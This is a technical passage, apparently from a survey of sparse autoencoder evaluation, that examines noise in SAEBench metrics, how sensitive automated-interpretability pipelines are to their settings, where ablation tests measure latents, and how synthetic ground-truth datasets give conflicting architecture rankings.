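Public collections of autoencoders for newer models also make some comparisons impossible. Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training throughout, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that Gemma Scope 2's medium-sparsity autoencoders exist for only some layers. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) offers L0 values of only 50 and 100, both below the level that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend. For its two largest models by total parameters, the 32,000-latent autoencoders have an L0 of 50 and the 128,000-latent ones an L0 of 100, so comparing the published autoencoders for these models cannot separate the effect of dictionary size from that of sparsity.

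## Fixing metric settings and measuring noise

Most of the score gaps in the comparisons so far come from one evaluation of one trained autoencoder of each design. A new random seed in training or evaluation can change the score, so two equally good designs can score differently. To judge a gap, a researcher needs to measure both evaluation noise, which is how much the score varies when someone retests the same autoencoder, and training noise, which is how much it varies when someone retrains the same design. Settings that papers rarely report, such as the text used to test a latent's description, can affect the score more than either kind of noise.

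### Repeating an evaluation on one autoencoder

David Chanin, one of SAEBench's co-authors, measured evaluation noise in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin ran each evaluation five times with different seeds on one of Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders, a JumpReLU design with 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The runs did not reuse stored activations, so they were independent. The autoencoder was the same each time, so any spread in the scores is evaluation noise.

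The table gives selected results. The last column is the smallest gap between two autoencoders that a single run of each can establish, as derived below. For SCR and TPP, the number of latents is how many the evaluator deletes.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
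| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The metric in the first row, sae-probes, is a version of sparse probing that was added to SAEBench after publication. It uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each classifier by cross-validation, testing several settings on held-out parts of the training data. With one latent, its standard deviation is about a ninth of the original metric's. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from the extra datasets and how much from the tuning.

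TPP's noise is large mainly relative to its score. Deleting 20 latents damages the classifiers so little that the average score is only 0.045, and the standard deviation is 36% of that. With 500 latents, the standard deviation is 3% of the average. The number of latents deleted also varies between papers. Karvonen and colleagues use 20 for their main SAEBench results, while Chanin treats 10 as standard.

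RAVEL's combined score is the average of two rates: how often intended changes succeed and how often other facts stay the same. Across seeds, these rates have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but their average has one of only 0.001, so a seed that raises one rate must lower the other by nearly the same amount. A paper that reported only the success rate would need a gap of 0.075 between scores, instead of 0.004, to distinguish a difference from seed noise.

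These figures are a rough guide for other autoencoders. Chanin repeated the exercise on a smaller Gemma Scope autoencoder and on one each for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. The standard deviation of SCR with 10 latents stayed between 0.005 and 0.009, but for TPP with 50 latents it ranged from 0.003 on Llama to 0.025 on the smaller Gemma autoencoder, so it is safer to measure the noise on the autoencoders being compared. All the repeated runs on the four autoencoders took about 40 hours on one H100 graphics card and $30 of calls to a commercial language model, so most authors could do the same.

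### The minimum reliable difference

Suppose two autoencoders have the same true score on a metric, and each evaluation adds an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gap between one score from each then has variance $2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If $\sigma$ were known exactly, 95% of gaps would be smaller than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\sigma$.

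In practice a researcher has only an estimate $s$ from a few runs. With five runs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times $s$. Student's t-distribution allows for this uncertainty by replacing 1.96 with a larger number, 2.776 for five runs:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

Two equally good autoencoders would differ by more than this in about 5% of comparisons.

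Ghosh and colleagues reported SCR scores of 0.261 for BatchTopK and 0.433 for Matryoshka, both for 65,000-latent autoencoders at an L0 of 80. The standard deviation for SCR with 20 latents is 0.008, so the minimum reliable difference is 0.031. The gap of 0.172 is more than five times that minimum, so evaluation noise cannot explain it.

On one-latent sparse probing, the same two autoencoders scored 0.731 and 0.782. The gap of 0.051 exceeds the threshold of 0.035, but by a smaller margin. The ReLU autoencoder with a much higher L0 beat the better Matryoshka autoencoder on this metric by 0.037, which is barely above the threshold.

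Some of the other gaps are smaller than their noise thresholds. BatchTopK's lead on automated interpretability is 0.011 and the threshold is 0.016, so those two runs do not show which design is ahead. The reversal on RAVEL at an L0 of 160 is also doubtful. RAVEL's standard deviation on the smaller Gemma Scope autoencoder is 0.003, which gives a threshold of about 0.012, and BatchTopK's lead in the smaller dictionary was only 0.009.

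Averaging several evaluations of each autoencoder lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs of each, it becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$$

where $t$ is the matching value from Student's distribution. This comes to $2.27s$ for three runs and $1.46s$ for five. (The paper itself prints $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which are lower than its formula gives.) For one-latent sparse probing, five runs of each autoencoder would reduce the threshold from 0.035 to about 0.013.

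The rule applies to one comparison on one metric. If a paper compares two equal designs on eight independent metrics, the chance that at least one gap passes is $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%. Many small gaps in the same direction can also be convincing together, even when none passes alone. JumpReLU's small leads over TopK on SCR in *AbsTopK* are an example. If the two designs were equal and the eight settings independent, one of them would lead in all eight less than 1% of the time.

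The threshold may also be too strict when both evaluations use the same seed, and so the same examples, because part of the error then cancels. A more serious limitation is that the threshold can be too lenient because it leaves out training noise.

### Scores that fall during training

A score can be stable across repeated evaluations and still measure quality poorly. Chanin therefore also tracked scores during training, reasoning that a good metric should not get steadily worse as an autoencoder learns. The experiment used two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, each with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50 or 100. Each was trained on 1.5 billion tokens, three times as many as in SAEBench, with 28 checkpoints saved.

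Reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's combined score all improved with more training, but SCR and TPP with 500 deleted latents fell. TPP fell by 0.026 to 0.062 per billion tokens, depending on the autoencoder. TPP rose for all four autoencoders with 10 deleted latents but fell for all four with 50 or more, so this setting determines whether training appears to help or harm.

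SCR has this problem even with few latents. With 20 latents, both BatchTopK autoencoders lost about 0.07 per billion tokens, while the Matryoshka one with an L0 of 50 gained 0.008. Matryoshka's lead at that L0 therefore widened by about 0.07 per billion tokens, more than twice the minimum reliable difference. A benchmark using autoencoders trained for longer would show a larger SCR lead for Matryoshka.

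Chanin concludes that a metric that falls during training must be responding to something other than quality, and recommends dropping both SCR and TPP. This argument is strongest when 500 latents are deleted. These autoencoders use only 50 or 100 latents on a typical token, so deleting 500 probably removes much more than the intended concept. When only 20 are deleted, SCR may be falling because the autoencoder is getting worse. Longer training may spread gender over more latents, just as it increased absorption in Ghosh and colleagues' large BatchTopK autoencoder. The training curves alone cannot show whether this is happening, but Chanin's tests on artificial data with known features give further reasons to distrust both metrics.

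The same runs show how well each metric separates four clearly different autoencoders. Chanin removed each curve's smooth trend to measure the jitter between checkpoints, then divided the spread between the autoencoders' average scores by that jitter. The ratio was 14.2 for squared reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 4.2 for one-latent sparse probing and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Automated interpretability has a low ratio, even though it varies little between seeds, because the four autoencoders score so similarly on it that the jitter is more than half as large as the spread.

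### Four variants of one architecture

Papers more often compare small variations on a design than very different designs. To test this case, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differ only in how many nested groups each training step samples, from one to four. Each variant had three training seeds, and training lasted 300 million tokens. The twelve resulting autoencoders each have nine usable checkpoints, which gives 108 scores per metric.

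The variation in those scores comes from the variant, the training seed and the checkpoint. In simulations of pure noise, the variant's share of the variation exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one trial in a thousand, so Chanin took a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that a metric can tell the variants apart. The table gives the shares for some of the metrics.

| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
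|---|---|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Only seven of 34 metrics pass. They are squared error, variance explained, the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions, the share of latents that ever activate, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score. The 34 include many settings of the same tests. SCR and TPP each appear seven times, once for each number of deleted latents. Among the seven that pass, squared error, variance explained and cosine similarity measure nearly the same thing.

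The training-seed column shows that retraining the same variant accounts for 71% of the variation in one-latent sparse probing and 68% in SCR with 20 latents. Evaluating one autoencoder a hundred times would therefore give a very precise score for that autoencoder, but it would not show how well the design does on average. The shares are rough estimates because they come from only three seeds, and the checkpoint share includes some real improvement during training, but the differences between metrics are large.

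On nine of the 34 metrics, each training seed has a different winner. These include one-latent sparse probing, SCR with 10 latents, and TPP with 10 or 20. Two researchers who each trained every variant once, using different seeds, would report different clear winners on these metrics. The count itself proves little, because random winners would differ across all three seeds 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 of the 34 metrics. Nine other metrics had the same winner for every seed, compared with about two expected by chance.

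Even the metrics that can separate the variants rank different ones first. The variant with one sampled group scores best on the reconstruction measures for every seed, while the variant with two scores best on sae-probes with five latents. This may be a small version of the trade-off between Matryoshka and BatchTopK, and more seeds would not remove it.

Chanin also measured how closely the metrics agree, using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau. Among metrics whose signal at least matched their jitter, the average correlation was 0.44 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders but only 0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants. Even the two sparse probing rankings of the variants, one using one latent and the other using ten, had a correlation of −0.4. Individual correlations are coarse because each ranking has only four autoencoders, but the averages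 fit the other evidence that SAEBench can rank very different autoencoders more consistently than similar ones.

### Evidence for a small improvement

Suppose a paper proposes a new sparsity penalty and reports a gain of 0.02 on one-latent sparse probing, based on one autoencoder of each kind. The gain is below the threshold of 0.035, so it could be evaluation noise. Running each evaluation five times would bring the threshold below 0.02, but the gain could still come from a lucky training seed. Checking for this would require training several autoencoders with each penalty and comparing the gap between the two averages with the spread within each group. *Feature Hedging* took this approach in its ten-seed comparison.

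Training takes little compute at this scale. Each of the 300-million-token runs took about three hours on an H100, so five seeds for each of two designs would take about 30 hours. The 1.5-billion-token runs took about 12 hours each, so Chanin trained only one seed of each in the first experiment.

Two designs may differ even when a test detects no difference, because a real gain of 0.02 may be too small for the metric to pick up. The field advances by small steps, so researchers who adopt whichever variant won the last noisy comparison will build on some useless changes and discard some real improvements. They can address this by using less noisy metrics, such as sae-probes, or by describing the designs as tied.

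Matryoshka's large leads over BatchTopK on SCR and absorption are less vulnerable to noise, although doubts about SCR itself remain and Chanin did not measure the noise in absorption or unlearning. The differences among TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated are smaller, so researchers need to train each design repeatedly before they can rank them on most concept metrics.

### Pipeline choices in automated interpretability

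Repeated runs of SAEBench's automated interpretability metric agree closely because each run uses the same pipeline. Other papers use different texts, language models and scoring methods, and their scores may not be comparable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much these choices matter. They tested BatchTopK, Matryoshka and ReLU autoencoders on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with roughly 160 to 270 latents in most experiments. They varied four parts of the pipeline:

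- **Corpus.** The passages came from the Pile (the mixed collection on which both sets of autoencoders were trained), general web text, Wikipedia or computer code.
- **Draw.** The explainer saw ten passages, drawn at random from the 100 that activate the latent most.
- **Explainer.** Either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the description.
- **Wording.** The scorer saw the original description or one of three paraphrases.

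They also used four scoring methods. Detection is the closest to SAEBench's, since a second model identifies which passages activate the latent. In simulation, that model predicts how strongly the latent activates. In fuzzing, it judges whether marked words are the ones that activate the latent. Purity measures whether the passages with the strongest activations are the ones that express the described concept.

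The table divides the variation in scores among the four pipeline choices and the architecture. Each cell gives the percentage for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| Scoring method | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
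| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

Architecture accounts for 3% or less in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, detection on Apertus, it accounts for 15%, still well below the corpus's share. The percentages are approximate because van der Ben and colleagues did not run every combination of choices. Some of the corpus effect is legitimate, since a latent for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores for the same latent were also inconsistent between the Pile and general web text, where specialization is a less likely explanation.

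The scoring method can also change which autoencoder ranks first. On Pythia, ReLU has the highest average on simulation (0.756, compared with 0.602 for Matryoshka) and on purity. Matryoshka is highest on detection (0.678, compared with 0.658 for ReLU), and BatchTopK is highest on fuzzing. A paper could therefore present any of the three as the most interpretable by its choice of scoring method. Except on simulation, these leads are about 0.02 or less, and changing the draw alone moved the average detection score of a single autoencoder by 0.018.

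A latent's score can change even when its description does not. In all five draws for one latent on Pythia, the explainer described it in almost the same words, as detecting algebraic equations or mathematical expressions. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking that the descriptions were similar would not have revealed this instability, which Van der Ben and colleagues attribute to the passages used for scoring.

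These results seem to conflict with the standard deviation of 0.004 that Chanin found for automated interpretability, but much of the difference comes from averaging. SAEBench averages over 1,000 latents, so random errors in individual scores largely cancel, and it keeps the rest of the pipeline fixed. Its average can be stable even when individual scores are not, which matters to researchers who use individual scores to select latents. On Pythia, the ten latents with the best detection scores in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another only about twice as much as expected by chance, and on Apertus the overlap was no better than chance.

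However, averaging over latents does not always reduce the noise. The mean simulation score over about 240 latents on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. Independent errors in that many latents would not produce so wide a range, so something about each draw must have affected many latents at once.

Two autoencoders can therefore be compared on automated interpretability only if the same pipeline scored both. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that papers state the corpus, the number of passages and how they were selected, the number of draws, and the explainer's exact version. They also propose repeating the evaluation with several draws and measuring what share of the variation comes from lasting differences between latents. They treat a share below one half as poor. A shared pipeline makes a comparison fair, but only a test on several corpora can show whether the same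 architecture would win with another reasonable corpus.

### The token at which an ablation test measures a latent

Some papers test latents more directly by removing one latent's contribution at a token and measuring how much the language model's next-token predictions change. The test replaces $h_t$ with $h_t - a_t d$, where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $a_t$ is the latent's strength there, and $d$ is the latent's direction. A latent is active on many tokens, so researchers have to choose where to run the test, and they usually choose the token where the latent is most active.

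Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that this choice depends on the dictionary. Suppose two dictionaries each have a latent for French cities, and removing either latent has an effect of 0.9 at one token and 0.3 at another. The usual test measures each latent at the token where it is most active. If that is the first token for one latent and the second token for the other, their scores are 0.9 and 0.3. The latents seem to differ by a factor of three, although they have the same effect at each token.

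Noël checked how often this mismatch occurs by pairing latents with similar directions across six Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer. The paired latents were most active at the same token in only 30% to 48% of cases, depending on which two dictionaries were compared. Even among pairs with nearly identical directions, the figure was at most about 60%.

To measure the effect on a comparison, Noël trained six small TopK autoencoders from the same random starting weights and changed one aspect of training in each, such as a lower learning rate, a lower L0 or a different data order. Because the six shared starting weights, a given latent has roughly the same meaning in all of them, unlike in separately released dictionaries. Noël then tested the latents twice, first at each dictionary's preferred tokens and then at tokens where the latent was active in all six.

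On Gemma-2-2B, disagreement between dictionaries about particular latents accounted for 7.6% of the variation when each dictionary was tested on its own tokens, and a share indistinguishable from zero when all were tested on shared tokens. On Gemma-3-1B, the share fell from 11.9% to 2.4%. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore came from testing the dictionaries on different tokens. In an earlier version of the paper, Noël used only each dictionary's own tokens and concluded that causal importance is not a property of a latent, but he withdrew that conclusion after making the correction.

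More evaluation text does not solve the problem. On Gemma-2-2B, increasing the text from 96 to 1,536 sequences lowered the share of latents with the same preferred token in two dictionaries from 18% to 10%, because there were more tokens to choose from.

The size of the correction is less certain on Gemma-3-1B. The rule for choosing shared tokens favoured those where the latent activated strongly in all six dictionaries, which might hide real disagreement. With a second rule that avoids this bias, the figure stayed at zero on Gemma-2-2B but fell only to 6.3% on Gemma-3-1B. The corrected results also cover only latents that are active at common tokens in all six dictionaries. These made up 55% of the latents tested on Gemma-2-2B and 35% on Gemma-3-1B.

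Two other settings can be just as important. The first is whether to divide the effect of removing a latent by the size of the resulting change in the activation. Some researchers do this because removing a strongly active latent changes the activation more than removing a weak one. Noël compared the least often active latents in a trained dictionary with similarly rare latents in a random one. The trained latents had 0.68 times the effect of the random ones before this division and 1.69 times the effect after it, so dividing reversed the order. The second setting is whether to include the start-of-text token, which has an unusually large activation. Including it lowered one Gemma Scope dictionary's variance explained from 0.863 to −3.5.

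Noël audited five papers that use this kind of test and found that four did not state where they measured each latent, while the fifth used one hand-picked token. Those four may have controlled for position without saying so, but readers cannot compare their numbers without knowing where the latents were measured. The finding applies to claims that one dictionary's individual latents influence the model more than another's. It does not carry over directly to SCR and TPP, which delete sets of latents, or to RAVEL, which copies values between inputs.

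## Checking sparse autoencoder metrics against known features

A metric can have low noise and still be invalid. Counting the latents in a dictionary gives the same result every time, for example, but doesn't measure whether any latent matches a concept. Since the features of a real language model are unknown, researchers test metrics on artificial activations built from features they have chosen. They train autoencoders on these activations and check whether the metric gives higher scores to the autoencoders that recover those features. SCR and TPP do badly on this test, which weakens the evidence for Matryoshka's lead in SAEBench. But the way researchers make the artificial data also affects which architecture performs best.

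### How SynthSAEBench makes its data

In February 2026 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who also wrote *Sparse but Wrong*, released *SynthSAEBench*, a source of artificial data on a much larger scale than the toy examples in most papers. Its standard version has 16,384 features, each a fixed direction in a space of 768 dimensions. To make one activation, the software picks the active features, gives each a strength, and adds them up:

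$$x = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (zero if the feature is inactive), and $b$ is a fixed offset. About 34 features are active at a time. The autoencoder must learn the directions from $x$ alone.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to make the data resemble a language model's activations. The features overlap because 16,384 directions cannot all be at right angles in 768 dimensions. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the feature most similar to it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Some features also tend to occur together. The most common feature is active 40% of the time and the rarest 0.05%.

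The data also have a hierarchy, in which 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. Each tree has one general feature at the top, four narrower ones below it, and two more levels that branch in the same way. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and only one of four siblings can be active at once. For instance, "dog" and "bird" could be siblings under "animal". This arrangement encourages absorption because "dog" never occurs without "animal".

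Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training autoencoders with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect real models to have more features than any dictionary has latents.

### Two ways to score the recovered features

The first ground-truth score measures how closely the latents' directions match the features' directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarity across pairs. The paper calls this the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), but "direction score" is clearer here because another paper uses MCC for something else. A direction score of 1 means that every latent points exactly along its paired feature.

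The second score, F1, measures whether latents are active at the right times. A latent's precision $P$ is the share of its activations on which the matching feature is present. Its recall $R$ is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent is active. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a latent is active 100 times, its feature is present for 80 of them, and the feature appears 160 times in all. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.62.

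The two scores can disagree even though both use the true features. At a higher L0, latents are active more often, so they produce fewer false negatives but more false positives. In most architectures, F1 falls as a result, while the direction score stays level or rises slightly.

Matryoshka does best on both scores in *SynthSAEBench*, although it reconstructs the activations poorly. Its F1 peaks at about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reach 0.97, so the activations contain more information about the features than any of the autoencoders extract.

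### How well three metrics track the true features

For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on these data, covering five architectures at seven L0 levels from 15 to 45. The architectures are ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. Matching Pursuit selects its latents one at a time instead of all at once.

Chanin then built artificial versions of three SAEBench metrics. In the sparse probing tasks, a probe predicts whether a particular feature is active, or whether a combination such as "this feature or that one" is. The combinations imitate concepts like "the letter L", which a model might represent with separate features for the capital and lowercase letter. TPP uses groups of four sibling features in place of professions, and SCR uses pairs of features from different trees in place of profession and gender. Automated interpretability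 and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin could not test them this way.

The table gives Spearman rank correlations between each metric and the two ground-truth scores. The features in these tasks are among the 4,096 most common, which the autoencoders have enough latents to represent.

| Metric | Correlation with direction score | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
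| Sparse probing, single features, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations, 16 latents | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 100 latents deleted | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either score. With 35 independent autoencoders, a metric unrelated to quality would usually have a correlation between about −0.33 and +0.33.

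Sparse probing passes the check, but it does not distinguish good autoencoders well from each other. With 16 latents, almost all trained autoencoders detect single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their direction scores range from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP with 10 deleted latents does not correlate with the direction score, and autoencoders with a better F1 tend to score worse on TPP. As a control, Chanin also ran TPP on features outside the 4,096 most common. TPP should have little to measure there, yet its correlation with the direction score rises to +0.42.

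SCR is a fairly good guide to autoencoder quality when the evaluator deletes 10 latents, but it tends to score worse autoencoders higher when the evaluator deletes 500. Chanin built a perfect "oracle" autoencoder from the 4,096 most common features, with latents that are active exactly when those features are. Even with 10 latents deleted, SCR ranks the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

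Chanin does not establish why, but the cause may be that SCR deletes a fixed number of latents. The oracle has one latent per feature, and the attribute to be removed consists of one or two features, so deleting 10 latents also removes at least eight that represent something else. An autoencoder that spreads the attribute over 10 latents would lose only that attribute, so SCR could give it a higher score than the oracle even though its dictionary is less accurate.

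The drop to −0.64 is weaker evidence against SAEBench's published ranking than it first appears. Deleting 500 latents removes 12% of a 4,096-latent dictionary but less than 1% of a 65,536-latent one. At SAEBench's main setting of 20 deletions, SCR still correlates positively with the direction score, though Chanin checked this on only 15 of the autoencoders. SAEBench's users mostly care about comparing architectures, but the correlations also reflect differences in L0. A metric could therefore do well by ranking L0 levels correctly while ranking architectures badly at any one level.

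SCR and TPP did better in another of Chanin's tests, which shuffled the directions of the latents in a real Gemma Scope autoencoder. Each latent was still active at the usual times but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Sparse probing hardly changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and automated interpretability stayed at 0.790. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, TPP from 0.046 to 0.004, and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290. Sparse probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents are active, so they cannot detect wrong directions. A benchmark without SCR and TPP would need a reconstruction metric or, on Gemma models, RAVEL to detect this fault.

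### Matryoshka's tally without SCR and TPP

Matryoshka led on five of SAEBench's eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and, narrowly, sparse probing. Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, in which case Matryoshka would lead on three of the six remaining metrics.

Ghosh and colleagues' published scores for Matryoshka and BatchTopK at an L0 of 80 show how this affects a direct comparison. Each cell gives the number of metrics on which Matryoshka scores higher, then the number on which BatchTopK does.

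| Metrics counted | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 5–3 | 5–3 |
| Without TPP | 4–3 | 4–3 |
| Without SCR and TPP | 3–3 | 3–3 |
| Without SCR, TPP and absorption | 2–3 | 2–3 |

The tie in the third row does not reflect the size of the differences between the two methods. At 65,000 latents, Matryoshka's mean over the six remaining metrics (with absorption subtracted from 1) is 0.706, compared with 0.676 for BatchTopK. This lead depends on absorption, and without that metric BatchTopK is ahead by 0.661 to 0.652.

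The case for removing TPP is stronger than for removing SCR. With few deletions, TPP is very noisy on real models and has no relation to the direction score on artificial data. SCR with 20 deletions is less noisy and has some relation to the direction score, but the oracle result and SCR's decline during training are reasons for caution. Matryoshka's majority therefore depends on whether a researcher keeps SCR.

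A researcher could avoid the argument by ranking architectures on the true features instead. Matryoshka ranks first on them in *SynthSAEBench*, but not on every artificial dataset.

### Two artificial datasets with different winners

Matching Pursuit autoencoders have the best reconstruction in *SynthSAEBench* but low direction and F1 scores. At each step, the autoencoder selects the latent that best matches the part of the activation not yet explained and subtracts that latent's contribution. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions to change how much the features overlap. With more overlap, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance, but its direction and F1 scores fell. They conclude that Matching Pursuit uses chance overlaps to improve reconstruction without learning the features.

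Suppose the unexplained part contains one feature with a strength of 4, and the autoencoder has no latent for it. A latent for an unrelated feature has a cosine similarity of 0.15 with the missing feature. Selecting that latent with a strength of 0.6 improves reconstruction slightly, lowering the squared error from 16 to 15.64, but the autoencoder now has an active latent for a feature that is absent.

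Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) obtained a very different result in *Beyond SAEs*. They propose ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with an optimization procedure that finds the best set of strengths for each activation. They compared it with six existing designs on artificial data, and ConSDL recovered the features almost perfectly. In their simplest setting, the existing designs' direction scores ranged from 0.82 for Matryoshka to 0.99 for Matching Pursuit.

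The two groups made their data in different ways:

| | *SynthSAEBench* | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| True features | 16,384 | 3,072 to 12,288 |
| Latents in each autoencoder | 4,096 | Same as the number of features |
| Features active at once, on average | 34 | 60 |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees covering 10,880 features | None |
| Features that tend to occur together | Yes | No |
| Feature frequencies | Uneven | Equal, or uneven to three degrees |
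| Training data | 200 million activations | 1 million activations, each used five times |

Hierarchy doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, even though Matryoshka's nested loss is meant to keep a general latent active alongside a specific one. Choi and colleagues tested 16 combinations of dictionary size and feature frequency without a hierarchy, and Matryoshka has a better direction score than Matching Pursuit in 10. The table shows their results with 3,072 features. The exponent $\beta$ sets how uneven the frequencies are, so that the $r$-th most common feature appears in proportion to $r^{-\beta}$.

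| Frequencies | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Matching Pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ($\beta = 0$) | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| $\beta = 0.7$ | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Matching Pursuit goes from nearly perfect to the worst of the three when some features become much rarer than others. Changing the feature frequencies alone reverses the ranking of Matching Pursuit and Matryoshka, so hierarchy cannot fully explain the disagreement over them.

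Hierarchy better explains the disagreement over Matryoshka and BatchTopK. Matryoshka scores lower than BatchTopK in 15 of the 16 flat settings and ties in the other, but it scores higher on the hierarchical data, as one would expect if the nested loss helps only when there are general and specific features to keep apart. With a flat set of features, the loss forces the early latents to reconstruct activations made mostly of features they do not represent.

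The number of latents may also matter, particularly for Matching Pursuit. In Choi and colleagues' data, every feature can have its own latent, so selecting the best match at each step can eventually explain the whole activation. In the other dataset, three quarters of the features have no latent, so Matching Pursuit has more chances to select a wrong latent for a small improvement.

Neither group ran the experiment that would separate these causes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried a deeper hierarchy but didn't test data without one, and Choi and colleagues didn't test hierarchical data. The experiment would be easy to run, since the *SynthSAEBench* software lets users change any of these properties and an autoencoder trains in 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 graphics card. Running ConSDL on the hierarchical data would also be useful, because its encoder is more elaborate than an ordinary one,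 and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that elaborate encoders are prone to exploiting chance overlaps.

Each dataset suits the method that does best on it. Choi and colleagues choose features independently, with nearly orthogonal directions, which matches the usual assumptions in the theory behind ConSDL. The other dataset has hierarchical features, which suit Matryoshka. Neither choice is unreasonable, but a researcher who saw only one dataset would rank a different method first depending on which one it was.

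Changing a single property can also alter the ranking of architectures within *SynthSAEBench*. When the strength of each feature varies a lot from one activation to the next, the plain ReLU design has the best direction score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why.

How well a metric appears to work can also depend on the data. Chanin repeated the metric tests on three variations of the standard data, training five autoencoders on each. SCR's correlation with the direction score was +0.90 when strengths varied more, +0.30 when features were rarer, and −0.10 when they were more common. Chanin treats this as further evidence against SCR. But sparse probing's correlation ranged from 0.00 to +1.00 across the same variations, and Chanin attributes the zero to an irregular relation between L0 and the direction score. With only five autoencoders, swapping two neighbours in a ranking can lower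 a perfect correlation to 0.90, so neither range is good evidence about a metric.

### How far artificial results apply to real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their artificial data as a lower bound on difficulty. Sparse autoencoders assume that features are directions that add together, and the data satisfy that assumption exactly. They argue that a design that fails on these data is unlikely to work on a real model. The argument holds only if real activations are at least as hard in every other respect. A design could do better on a real model if the model's features overlap less than the artificial ones or occur at frequencies that suit that design.

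They also note that their data reproduce several findings from real models, including Matryoshka's strong results despite poor reconstruction and the similarity of JumpReLU and BatchTopK. This is encouraging, but they included hierarchy and correlation because earlier work had linked them to known failures of autoencoders. Using the data to judge SAEBench is also somewhat circular. Part of the evidence that the data are realistic is that Matryoshka wins on both the data and SAEBench, but its lead in SAEBench depends partly on SCR and TPP, which Chanin then uses the data to reject.

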